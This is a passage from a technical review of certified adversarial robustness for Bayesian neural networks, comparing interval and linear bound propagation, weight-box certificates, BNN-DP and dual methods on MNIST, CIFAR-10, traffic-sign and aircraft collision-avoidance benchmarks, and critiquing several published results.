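The BNN figures come from IBP and LBP, while the figures for ordinary networks come from stronger verifiers. This difference matters more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. For Gowal and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, IBP alone certified 44.1% and the exact solver 50.0%. None of these studies of ordinary networks includes Fashion-MNIST, so the table has no figure to compare with the BNN's 73% on that dataset.

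The teachers in AD-CERT show the same contrast between PGD and IBP training that Wicker and colleagues found. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher kept 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The student kept 68.4% accuracy under the same attacks, and its certified accuracy was 65.1%.

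### Was the CIFAR-10 result state of the art?

Wicker and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result of about 50% at 1/255 compares less well with certified training than their description suggests. They call it comparable with the state of the art for adversarially trained ordinary networks, citing a 2019 paper on certifying convolutional networks. But Gowal and colleagues had already certified 50.0% at 2/255, and they list an ordinary network from another group in 2018 that reached 53.9%. A certificate at 2/255 also covers 1/255, so both networks would have scored at least as high on the BNN's easier test. The current figure, AD-CERT's 65.1% at 2/255, is about 15 points above the BNN's.

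A fairer comparison is with Gowal and colleagues' small network. The supplement to the BNN paper describes nearly the same design, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. The main text describes a larger network, so it is unclear which one produced the results. The small ordinary network had a certified accuracy of 43.6% at 2/255 and a clean accuracy of 60.5%. Its certified accuracy at 1/255 must lie between these, as the BNN's 50% does. An ordinary network trained specifically for 1/255 might do better, because certified training usually reduces clean accuracy less when the perturbation is smaller. On this evidence, the BNN did roughly as well as a similar ordinary network, with no sign of a large benefit from averaging.

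### Other explanations for the gap on MNIST

The BNN had a single fully connected hidden layer, while all of Gowal and colleagues' networks used convolutions, so the 22-point gap on MNIST does not show that a posterior makes certification harder. Gowal and colleagues concluded that IBP training strongly limits a network's effective capacity, so larger networks are often preferable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their certified accuracy rose from 43.6% for the small network to 50.0% for the large one. Going from one hidden layer to a deep convolutional network on MNIST could have a larger or smaller effect.

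Wicker and colleagues also trained for fewer epochs than were used for the ordinary networks. On MNIST they used 20 rather than 100 for every method except HMC, and on CIFAR-10 they used 45 rather than 3,200. Gowal and colleagues found that cutting training to 350 epochs, with smaller batches, lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 32.0% to 28.3%. They also got their best MNIST result at ε = 0.1 by training at 0.2, a margin of 100%, compared with the 10% that Wicker and colleagues used.

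The two groups' losses differ in a way that may matter even more. Gowal and colleagues add two separate losses:

−κ log p_clean − (1 − κ) log p_IBP

As p_IBP approaches zero, this loss grows without limit, whereas the robust likelihood's loss levels off at −log λ if p_clean is one. For an image that is far from certified, with two classes, p_clean = 1, p_IBP = 0.001, and λ = κ = 0.25, the gradient with respect to the worst-case margin is about 250 times smaller for the robust likelihood. Training with the robust likelihood can therefore make almost no progress on such images. This may be one reason why the BNNs certified only about as many images on MNIST as on Fashion-MNIST, although MNIST is the easier dataset.

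The bounds can also be tightened at the final layer. Wicker and colleagues bound each logit separately, whereas Gowal and colleagues bound the differences between logits, which allows shared influences to cancel. A hidden neuron that raises two logits equally can't change which is higher, but separate bounds include cases where it lowers one and raises the other. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, bounding the differences reduced the small network's verified error from 30.1% to 26.2% with one training loss and from 25.7% to 24.9% with another. The same method would work for a BNN, because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

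Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) showed in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that tuning the same method more carefully can even produce differences of several points. They ran an automated search over the settings of four certified training methods. For CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds alongside IBP during training, the search raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 57.1% to 60.9% and clean accuracy from 67.6% to 76.3%. They chose settings by their results on the test set, as is common in this field. When they used separate validation data instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. The best published figures for ordinary networks are therefore somewhat too high, although this can hardly account for a gap of 22 points.

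They also measured how much results vary between training runs, and treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant. AD-CERT's lead of 0.3 points over plain IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.1 is therefore insignificant, but its lead of nine points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is well above the threshold. A study of averaging would need to repeat the training several times and exceed the same threshold before it could attribute a small gain to the posterior.

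### A matched comparison

None of these studies compares a BNN with an ordinary network trained with the same architecture, loss and training budget. Wicker and colleagues also don't report how many images they could certify for single networks drawn from the IBP-trained posteriors. Their results therefore show that certified training works for BNNs, but not that averaging contributed to the certificates.

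A matched test would take little compute with SWAG, because the network at the mean of SWAG's Gaussian comes from the same training run as the BNN and needs only one IBP pass per image to certify. If IBP certified about 75% of the MNIST images for this network alone, averaging would have added nothing to the certified accuracy, and the operator could store and run one network instead of many.

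## Certifying the whole posterior with boxes of weights

A Gaussian posterior assigns probability to infinitely many networks, so checking samples one at a time can never cover all of it with certainty. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) cover a continuous range of networks with a single proof. They put a box around a sampled weight setting and prove that every network in the box is robust. The posterior probability of the box (its mass) is a guaranteed lower bound on probabilistic robustness, P_safe. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues extended the method to upper bounds and to the averaged prediction. The guarantees hold with certainty for the entire approximate posterior, but they become very loose as the number of weights grows.

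### Propagating inputs and weights together

The method repeats four steps:

1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting every weight vary by up to γ standard deviations in either direction.
3. Propagate the ε-ball of inputs and the box of weights through the network together, using IBP or LBP.
4. Keep the box if the correct class has the highest score for every input and every weight setting. Otherwise discard it.

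If the boxes H₁, H₂, … that remain don't overlap, their masses add up to a lower bound:

P_safe ≥ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ)

Ordinary IBP multiplies an uncertain input by a fixed weight. Here both factors are uncertain. If a weight w lies between w_L and w_U, and the incoming value z lies between z_L and z_U, the product is smallest and largest at corners of the rectangle they form:

min{w_L z_L, w_L z_U, w_U z_L, w_U z_U} ≤ wz ≤ max{w_L z_L, w_L z_U, w_U z_L, w_U z_U}

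For a weight w in [−1, 2] and a value z in [1, 3], the four products of the endpoints are −1, −3, 2 and 6, so wz lies in [−3, 6]. A neuron's lower bound is the sum of these lower ends over all its inputs, plus the lowest value of its bias. LBP instead bounds each product with linear functions. For example, if w_L and z_L are the lower ends of the two intervals, then (w − w_L)(z − z_L) is never negative, which gives wz ≥ w_L z + w z_L − w_L z_L.

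The mass of a box is easy to calculate when VI has fitted an independent Gaussian to each weight. If weight j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, and the box runs from lⱼ to uⱼ, then

P(box) = ∏ⱼ [ Φ((uⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ) − Φ((lⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ) ]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. HMC produces a finite list of samples instead, so each box has zero width and holds that sample's share of the total. For HMC, the method therefore amounts to certifying the stored networks one by one.

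Wicker and colleagues find an upper bound on P_safe by looking for boxes in which every network fails. They attack the sampled network to find a misclassified input, then propagate the box with that single input. If all networks in the box misclassify it, they subtract the box's mass from one.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a network has one input x, one weight w and two classes, and the correct class's score exceeds the other's by wx − 0.5. The posterior for w is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and the input can be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. A network is robust if 0.9w is above 0.5, which is true for 98.7% of the posterior.

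A box of two standard deviations around the mean runs from 0.6 to 1.4. The smallest of its four corner products is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is above 0.5, so the whole box is safe and P_safe is at least 95.4%. A box of three standard deviations runs from 0.4 to 1.6. Its smallest product is 0.36, so the proof fails and the box contributes nothing to the lower bound, although nearly all the networks in it are robust. Combining the first box with another safe box, from 1.4 to 1.8, raises the lower bound to 97.7%. The upper bound comes from the weights between 0.2 and 0.5, which all misclassify the input 0.9. These weights hold 0.6% of the posterior, so P_safe is at most 99.4%.

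### Bounding the averaged prediction

For decision robustness, which concerns the class chosen by the posterior average, a box no longer has to be safe. Let ℓᵢ be the lowest probability that any network in box Jᵢ gives to the correct class at any input in the ε-ball. The average probability of the correct class is then at least

Σᵢ P(Jᵢ) · ℓᵢ

throughout the ball. Weights outside the boxes add nothing to this sum, because the method assumes that they give the correct class a probability of zero. For a rival class it uses the highest probability in each box and assumes a probability of one outside. As with stored networks, the lower bound for the correct class must exceed the upper bound for every rival. Uncovered mass thus lowers one bound and raises the other, and no certificate is possible unless the boxes hold more than half of the posterior.

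In the one-weight example, the box from 0.6 to 1.4 has a worst score difference of 0.04, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.51. Multiplying by the mass of 0.954 gives a lower bound of 0.487, which is below one half, so the averaged prediction is not certified, even though the same box is enough to prove that 95.4% of the networks are robust. Splitting the box at w = 1 gives two halves with worst probabilities of 0.51 and 0.60 and a mass of 0.477 each. This raises the lower bound to 0.529, which certifies the prediction. The true worst value of the average is about 0.60.

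Splitting takes little compute with one weight, but splitting every weight's range once produces 2ⁿ boxes for n weights. The method also bounds each box at its own worst input, so it misses any cancellation between networks in different boxes, as does the certificate that bounds stored networks separately. IBP bounds for a box are never tighter than those for a single network inside it, so IBP can prove a box safe only if it could also certify the sampled network at its centre.

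### Why the bounds become loose

A Gaussian has 99.73% of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. If a box covers that range for each of n independent weights, it contains 0.9973ⁿ of the posterior, which is 76% for 100 weights and 6.7% for 1,000. A network with one input, two hidden layers of 48 neurons and one output has 2,497 weights and biases, so the box contains about 0.1% of its posterior. An ordinary network doesn't have this problem, because its single weight setting is a box of zero width that contains all the probability.

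Adding more boxes of the same size doesn't help much, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024, *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*). Even the figure of 0.1% assumes a box centred on the posterior mean. For the network with 2,497 weights, a box of the same size around a random sample holds less than 10⁻³⁷ of the posterior on average.

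Larger boxes gain mass quickly. For the same network, a box that extends about 3.6 standard deviations from the mean in each weight holds half of the posterior, and one that extends 4.5 holds 98%. But it is hard to prove that such a box is safe. Take a neuron with 512 inputs equal to 1, whose weights each have standard deviation σ. The sum of the weights has a standard deviation of about 23σ, because independent deviations mostly cancel. In a box that extends three standard deviations, all the weights can take their worst values together, which shifts the sum by 1,536σ. The proof must therefore cover networks whose sum is 68 standard deviations from its mean, which have practically no posterior probability. BNN-DP, a later method for decision robustness, avoids boxes of weights by propagating bounds from layer to layer.

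### Growing the safe boxes

In the 2020 method, the box size is the same for every image. Batten and colleagues instead start with a small box and enlarge it in equal steps until LBP can no longer prove that it is safe, then keep the last box it proved safe. Their second algorithm also computes how the margin changes with each weight, and extends the box less in directions where the margin falls. With the same sampled weights, both algorithms give a lower bound at least as high as the fixed boxes do.

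To compare the methods, they gave each the same number of LBP calls per image and tuned the size of the fixed boxes by search. The table gives the average certified lower bound on P_safe. In the CIFAR-10 network, only the last three layers have a distribution over weights.

| Network | ε | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
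| MNIST, 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The bounds more than double for the networks with one hidden layer, but hardly change for some of the deeper ones. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, and even at that size the largest network has no certified robustness. The CIFAR-10 row lists no input perturbation. The network there classifies 72% of clean images correctly, but the best bound is only 35.6%, so uncertainty in the weights alone makes the bound loose.

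The MNIST networks from the 2020 paper also have very narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about 10⁻⁵. If every weight from the 784 pixels to a hidden neuron moves by three standard deviations, the neuron's input changes by at most 0.024. Networks drawn from such a posterior are almost identical, so these certificates provide little evidence about averaging over diverse networks. For the network with one layer of 256 neurons, the bound on P_safe was above 99.9% or below 0.1% for 89.1% of correctly classified images. This is close to the result for an ordinary network, whose P_safe is always 0 or 1.

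Batten and colleagues trained two MNIST networks with broader posteriors, whose standard deviations were about 10⁻³. Under PGD at ε = 0.05, these networks were 70% and 54% accurate, compared with at most 42% for those with narrow posteriors. Batten and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the broader posteriors, but the two networks also had different layer sizes and were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the posterior's width.

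They also found an error in the program that accompanied the 2020 paper. Suppose a network has two weights, and one safe box holds the lower half of each weight's distribution while another holds the upper half of each. Each box has a mass of 25%, so together they hold 50%. The program merged the ranges separately for each weight, which gave 100% coverage of each, and then multiplied 100% by 100% to get a total of 100%. The method is correct, but the published bounds were too high, including values from 0.97 to 0.9999 for a BNN that issues warnings to pilots. The fixed-box figures in the table come from the corrected program.

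Researchers can also use safe boxes to change the posterior. According to Wicker and colleagues, Lechner and colleagues (2021) search for safe sets of weights in a BNN that controls a moving system, then set the posterior probability of all other weights to zero. Every remaining network is then safe, but Batten and colleagues note that the approach works only for small networks. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) cites two further papers by Wicker's group, from 2021 and 2024, on BNNs that make a series of predictions.

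### Aircraft collision avoidance

The largest application is the 2023 study of a system that advises pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. The system either reports that there is no conflict or recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It consists of 40 BNNs, each with one hidden layer of 125 neurons. Wicker and colleagues divided the whole input space into 1.8 million regions and computed lower and upper bounds on P_safe for each, which took 61 hours. They called a region safe if more than 98% of the posterior provably gives the correct advice throughout it, and unsafe if less than 5% does.

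By this standard, Wicker and colleagues reported 74.0% of regions as certified safe, 20.6% as certified unsafe and 5.9% as undecided. The shares total 100.5% because the three counts exceed the stated total by about 11,000. The safe share was lowest for strong turns, at 53.4% for left turns and 55.0% for right turns. They suggest that there was less training data for these cases. Since the system's accuracy was 92%, they also conclude that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. That figure includes undecided regions, so the share they showed to lack robustness is closer to 12%.

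These certificates don't follow from the stated settings. Wicker and colleagues report five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations from a sampled weight setting. With four inputs and five outputs, each network has 1,255 weights and biases. A box of that size holds at most 0.9876¹²⁵⁵ of the posterior, or about 0.00002%, so five boxes can't prove that P_safe is above 0.98 or below 0.05. The error in the 2020 program would inflate the bounds in this way, but Batten and colleagues examined only that program. Unless the actual settings differed from the published ones, the percentages are a rough indication of the system's behaviour rather than a proof.

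For decision robustness, Wicker and colleagues used larger regions and compared BNNs trained with HMC and VI. The average certified lower bound was higher for HMC, which they interpret as greater robustness. The mean gap between the lower and upper bounds was 0.11 for HMC and 0.08 for VI. A few inputs had large gaps for HMC, up to 0.72, while the largest gap for VI was about 0.16.

The comparison favours HMC because its boxes have zero width, so its certificate covers only the stored samples, while the VI certificate must cover a continuous distribution. The priors also differed, with a variance of 2.5 for HMC and 0.5 for VI. HMC's higher bound could therefore come from the form of the posterior or the prior as well as from greater robustness. The VI gap of 0.08 is also a problem, because the gap can't be smaller than the posterior mass outside the boxes. The boxes would have to hold at least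 92% of the posterior, far more than the stated settings allow.

In the 2024 version, Wicker and colleagues repeated the test with both the standard likelihood and the robust likelihood, which penalises networks that small perturbations can fool. HMC needed many more samples to reach a useful bound, because each sample holds only a small share of the posterior. For VI with the robust likelihood, they report that a single, suitably wide box gave a lower bound of 0.8 on P_safe.

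### Digits and traffic signs

The 2023 study also includes an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained with VI and the robust likelihood. Over 1,000 test images, the average lower bound on the probability of the correct class stayed above 0.5 for ε up to 0.075. This average doesn't show how many images had a certificate. The network has about 100,000 weights, and the stated settings are again five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations, so the reported bounds are even harder to reconcile with the formula than those for the aircraft system.

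The traffic-sign experiment used colour photographs of two German signs, one for construction work and one for a 50 km/h speed limit. With ordinary Bayesian training, a convolutional BNN was 98% accurate, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify any image they tested. Robust training lowered accuracy to 72% and let them certify 53.8% of 250 images at ε = 2/255. For comparison, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust and would have a certified accuracy of 50% if both signs were equally common.

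They also certified uncertainty by proving that neither class could reach a probability of 0.55 anywhere in the ball. The proof succeeded for 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs. These results are less impressive than they look, because a model that is only 72% accurate on a choice between two signs may be uncertain about many inputs.

In the 2024 version, the training objective again mattered most. On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues could prove only low values of P_safe for BNNs trained with the standard likelihood, even at ε = 0.001. With the robust likelihood, they obtained useful bounds at ε = 0.1. Among the VI methods, Bayes by Backprop had the lowest bounds. Wicker and colleagues suspect that its posterior is wider, which would require wider boxes and loosen the bounds.

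None of the MNIST, traffic-sign or aircraft experiments includes an ordinary network as a control. For MNIST, Wicker and colleagues describe the result as on par with ordinary networks, citing other work that reports around 70% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.05. An average probability bound and accuracy under attack measure different things, so this comparison can't show whether the BNN had any advantage. The network at the posterior mean would again have been a simple control.

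### Statistical guarantees

Accepting a small chance of error removes the dependence on the number of weights. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, draw networks from the posterior, verify each one as an ordinary network, and estimate P_safe by the share that passes. To keep the error of this estimate within θ, except with probability β, it is enough to check

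n > ln(2/β) / (2θ²)

networks. Cardelli and colleagues set both θ and β to 0.075, which gives n = 292 whether the network has a thousand weights or a million. Their algorithm can stop earlier when nearly all or nearly none of the samples pass. If P_safe is clearly above 0.9, for example, it needs at most 181 samples.

The guarantee applies to each input separately, so with β = 0.075 we can expect up to seven or eight of 100 estimates to miss the true value by more than θ. This formula, too, requires independent samples, so the stated confidence doesn't strictly hold for HMC.

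Verifying each sampled network is the most computationally demanding step. Cardelli and colleagues used a full verifier only for a network that distinguishes ones from sevens, and only for changes to a small part of two images. They measured how often a perturbation could move a sampled network's softmax output by more than a chosen amount. As they enlarged the perturbation, robustness declined gradually for HMC and VI. For Monte Carlo dropout it dropped abruptly from 1 to 0, so the dropout samples behaved almost like a single ordinary network.

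In the experiments on all ten digits and on traffic signs, they replaced the verifier with FGSM and PGD attacks on each sampled network. The statistical guarantee therefore covers only how often the attack succeeds, and true robustness may be lower. HMC resisted strong attacks better than VI and dropout, although its accuracy on clean MNIST images was only about 87%. These experiments did not include an ordinary network for comparison.

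## Certifying the averaged prediction layer by layer

Certificates built from boxes of weights miss any cancellation between the boxes. Averaging over the weights at each input before searching for the worst input avoids this loss. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) does this one layer at a time, using dynamic programming, which solves a problem in stages, starting from the end. The algorithm bounds the exact average over the entire Gaussian posterior.

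### The backward recursion

Take a network with K hidden layers, and let W_k be the weights that lead out of layer k (biases work the same way). The value function V_k(z) is the average final output of the BNN, given that layer k has produced the output z. For a classifier, the recursion starts at the last layer and works backwards:

V_K(z) = E[ softmax(W_K z) ]

V_{k−1}(z) = E[ V_k( ReLU(W_{k−1} z) ) ]

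Each expectation is over the weights of one layer. If weights in different layers are independent, as they are in mean-field VI, then V₀(x) is the BNN's averaged prediction at the input x, by the law of total expectation.

The value functions contain no randomness but are too complicated to compute exactly, so BNN-DP bounds them. If a function bounds V_k from above or below everywhere, its average over the next set of weights bounds V_{k−1} in the same direction, so a bound at the last layer leads to a bound at the input. Within the ε-ball, the averaged prediction is therefore never below the smallest value of the final lower bound.

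Each step is tractable because a weighted sum with Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian. If a neuron's input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected output of its ReLU is

g(μ, σ) = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution function.

### One ReLU unit by hand

Suppose a network outputs v · ReLU(wx), where v and w are independent Gaussian weights with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the input x can be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1.

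1. For the last layer, V₁(z) = E[v] · z = z.
2. For the first layer, V₀(x) = E[ReLU(wx)] = g(x, x) = 1.083x.

The averaged output therefore lies between 0.975 and 1.192.

Now let each weight take any value within three standard deviations of its mean, from −2 to 4. The ReLU's output then ranges from 0 to 4.4, and multiplying by v gives a range from −8.8 to 17.6, about 120 times as wide as the true range of the average. Most of the extra width comes from letting the weights vary, not from an attacker changing the input. Even at exactly x = 1, the output ranges from −8 to 16, while the average is 1.083.

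Averaging first also accounts for cancellation between networks. If a margin is 0.2 + wδ and w has mean zero, individual networks can fail for positive or negative δ, but the recursion returns exactly 0.2 for every δ.

### Why the bounds need several pieces

In this example V₁ is a straight line, so it needs no approximation. With softmax or more hidden layers, the value functions are curved. A Gaussian weight and a neuron's input can both take any value, so a linear bound would have to hold over the whole real line. No straight line lies above ReLU everywhere, because its slope would have to be at least 1 on the right and at most 0 on the left. Softmax values stay between 0 and 1, so their only linear upper bounds are useless constants of 1 or more.

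BNN-DP therefore divides the possible outputs of each layer into regions: a main box that contains nearly all the probability, which it can split further, and everything outside. Each region Zⱼ has its own linear bound with slope aⱼ and intercept bⱼ. If h is the layer's random output, the bound for the layer before is

V_{k−1}(z) ≤ Σⱼ ( aⱼ · E[h · 1(h ∈ Zⱼ)] + bⱼ · Prob(h ∈ Zⱼ) )

where 1(h ∈ Zⱼ) equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. The outer region extends to infinity, but Gaussian probabilities shrink faster than a linear function grows, so its contribution stays finite.

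For a neuron whose input has mean m and standard deviation σ, Adams and colleagues bound the contribution of an infinite region by max(m, 0)/2 + σ/√(2π). This bound is correct for a tail that starts above the mean, but their proposition omits that condition, and without it the bound can fail. With m = 10 and σ = 1, for example, the region from 0 upwards contributes 10, but the formula gives 5.4. The certificates are therefore sound only if the program restricts this bound to tails that start above the mean.

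The computation grows polynomially with the number of layers and neurons. Splitting the main box takes time exponential in the number of neurons, but two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all the experiments.

### From logits to a predicted class

For classification, BNN-DP also divides the space of logits into regions and replaces softmax in each region by its lowest and highest values there. One box and its outside already give a simple test. Let P be a lower bound, valid at every input in the ball, on the posterior probability that a sampled network's logits fall in the box. Let lᵢ and hᵢ be the lowest and highest logits of class i in the box. The averaged prediction never prefers a rival j to the correct class c if

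exp(hⱼ) − exp(l_c) + (1/P − 1) · Σᵢ exp(hᵢ) ≤ 0

For example, suppose there are two classes, the correct class's logit lies between 1 and 3 in the box, and the other's is at most 0. The test then succeeds if P is at least 92.5%.

The test can succeed only if the correct class beats the rival throughout the box and P is above one half. At every input, more than half of the sampled networks must therefore be right, but they need not be the same networks. In the earlier example, three networks each drop to 0.4 at a different corner. Suppose that at every input at least two of them give the correct class 0.9. A box around the logits of whichever two do so has P = 2/3, so the test succeeds where separate bounds fail. But it can't certify the average of two networks that fail at different perturbations, because only one of them is right at each.

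Adams and colleagues note that the method could also bound a stored set of HMC samples jointly, as a weighted sum of networks, but they did not test this.

### The dual method with truncated weights

The main alternative comes from Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*. They also bound the averaged prediction, but by duality, a technique that turns a constrained optimisation problem into a search for good bounds. Let c(y) be the quantity that should stay negative on average, such as the rival's probability minus that of the correct class. For any functions λ₁, …, λ_K, the worst average of c over the ball is at most the sum of three parts:

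- the largest average of λ₁ over the inputs in the ball
- for each hidden layer k before the last, the largest value of E[λ_{k+1}(next layer) | z] − λ_k(z) over a box X_k of possible outputs z
- the largest value of c(y) − λ_K(y) over the possible final outputs y

Here K is the number of layers, including the output layer. If each λ_k is the corresponding value function for c, the second and third parts are zero and the bound is exact. So the ideal version of the dual method contains the same recursion as BNN-DP.

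In practice, Berrada and colleagues use linear functions for BNNs, so the differences don't vanish. They also truncate the Gaussian posterior at three standard deviations, because the boxes X_k must be finite. Each box must then contain every output the remaining weight values can produce, including those that arise only when many weights are extreme at once.

In the example with one ReLU, the input wx lies between −2.2 and 4.4 after truncation. The best line above ReLU on that interval has slope 2/3 and intercept 1.47, and averaging it gives an upper bound of 2.2. The best lower bound is 0.9. This range is about six times as wide as BNN-DP's, though far narrower than the range from −8.8 to 17.6. The dual method averages over weights, but the lines it averages must bound ReLU even for weights that almost never occur.

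Adams and colleagues object that the truncated method isn't fully formal, because at three standard deviations it can ignore almost the entire posterior. The method still gives a valid proof for a BNN that actually uses truncated weights. The objection is also much weaker at five standard deviations, which they tested too. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, a box that size contains about 97% of the posterior.

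### Tighter ranges for regression

In regression the BNN predicts a number, so there is no softmax to bound. Adams and colleagues trained a BNN with one hidden layer of 2,048 neurons on noisy samples from a sine curve. Over one interval of inputs, the dual method gave the averaged output a range of [−7.07, 9.31] at three standard deviations and [−1.68, 0.59] at one, whereas BNN-DP's bounds followed the true average closely. The dual method's range at three standard deviations narrowed to [−0.65, 1.54] for a BNN with two layers of 64 neurons and a less variable posterior.

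On a two-dimensional version of the sine data, the average width of BNN-DP's range at ε = 0.01 was 0.041 with 64 neurons in one hidden layer and 0.039 with 512. The dual method's range at three standard deviations grew from 0.8 to 2.5. The number of neurons has little effect on BNN-DP here because the last value function is exactly linear.

Depth removes much of this advantage. With three layers of 256 neurons, and at the much smaller ε of 0.0005, BNN-DP's range was 14.2 wide and the dual method's was 2,882 wide, and neither is useful. On data from a robot arm, the dual method's range for the same architecture was wider when the weights were truncated at three standard deviations (22 million) than at five (3.4 million). Truncating at five includes more weights, which should not narrow the range, so this suggests that the optimisation had not converged and that the most extreme ratios between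 the two methods are not very informative.

### Certified radii for image classifiers

For classifiers, Adams and colleagues measured the largest ε for which they could prove that the predicted class never changes, and averaged this value over 100 test images. They used VI without certified training. The table gives results for MNIST.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | BNN-DP | Dual, 5 standard deviations | Dual, 3 standard deviations |
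|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0090 | 0.0102 |
| 1 | 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0070 | 0.0073 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.0073 | 0.0041 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |

BNN-DP certifies radii about 1.5 to 2.3 times as large, although it covers the whole posterior. But its largest radius is less than four grey levels in an 8-bit image, and it falls to less than one with three hidden layers.

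BNN-DP is also faster, averaging 22 seconds on Fashion-MNIST compared with about 760 for the dual method. This is a 35-fold difference, although the paper's introduction describes it as around three orders of magnitude. The dual method solves its softmax problem exactly by going through a number of cases that grows as 3ᵈ for d classes (about 59,000 for ten), while BNN-DP uses the looser intervals.

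For convolutional networks, the order reverses and the dual method certifies larger radii than BNN-DP. With one convolutional layer on Fashion-MNIST, BNN-DP certified a radius of 0.00065, while the dual method reached 0.00112 when truncated at five standard deviations and 0.00122 at three. With three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, the radii were 0.00011, 0.00019 and 0.00021, respectively. Adams and colleagues explain that the dual method's truncation ignores a growing part of the posterior as networks get larger.

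That explanation is plausible at three standard deviations but weak at five. The Fashion-MNIST network has two 4 × 4 kernels and 64 hidden neurons, which implies roughly 80,000 weights. Truncating at five standard deviations would keep about 95% of its posterior, yet the dual method's radius is 1.7 times as large. Looser softmax bounds, or the dropout that these networks use in their convolutional layers, may explain more of the difference.

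### Ordinary networks with standard training

All these figures compare verifiers on the same BNNs, so they can't show whether averaging makes a network easier to certify. Published radii for ordinary networks allow a rough comparison. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports average radii for MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer and no defence against attacks. Its method uses linear bounds and certifies against one rival class at a time, either a random class or the runner-up (the class with the second-highest score).

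| Hidden layers | BNNs, all rivals | Ordinary, random rival | Ordinary, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0131–0.0150 | 0.0308 | – |
| 2 | 0.0049–0.0073 | 0.0221 | 0.0183 |
| 3 | 0.0032 (64 neurons) | 0.0082 | 0.0072 |

The ordinary networks' radii are about two to four times as large, partly because the BNN radii must hold against all nine rivals. However, changing from a random rival to the runner-up lowered the ordinary radii by only 13% to 17%, so the remaining rivals probably don't account for a twofold difference. Width is unlikely to explain it either, since an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons also had a radius of 0.031. The networks' accuracy could matter more, but Adams and colleagues don't report it for their BNNs.

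Better bounds widen the gap further. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) adapts the slope of the linear bound to each neuron, which raised the radii of the ordinary networks for random rivals to 0.0258 with two hidden layers and 0.0100 with three.

The BNNs may be no less robust than the ordinary networks. For the ordinary network with 20 neurons, an exact solver found an average radius of 0.078, about 2.5 times the certified one. Adams and colleagues report neither exact radii nor attacks for their BNNs, so looser bounds could account for the entire difference. This explanation is more likely because Feng and colleagues found no marked difference between BNNs and ordinary networks in their attacks.

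Certified accuracy shows a similar pattern. Berrada and colleagues tested BNNs from the 2020 study by Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues on 500 MNIST images, again after truncation at three standard deviations.

| BNN | ε | LBP | Dual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 128 | 0.025 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| 2 layers of 256 | 0.001 | 57.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 layers of 512 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 87.4% |
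| 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4% | 42.4% |

The dual method adds between 3 and 14 percentage points, but takes about nine minutes longer per image. For comparison, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports results for an ordinary MNIST network with two layers of 100 neurons, trained in the standard way. At ε = 0.02, the network's certified accuracy was 64.9% with fast linear bounds, 73.6% with the tightest bounds of that kind and 86.5% with an exact solver under a time limit. The two-layer BNNs have similar certified accuracy, but at a perturbation one-twentieth as large.

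The BNNs are wider, which may loosen their bounds. But their posteriors are very narrow, so averaging can hardly make the prediction less robust. The additional uncertainty in the weights probably makes its robustness harder to prove. Batten and colleagues also point out that exact solvers for ordinary networks don't apply directly to BNNs, because treating the weights as variables produces products of unknowns in every layer.

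### Certified uncertainty

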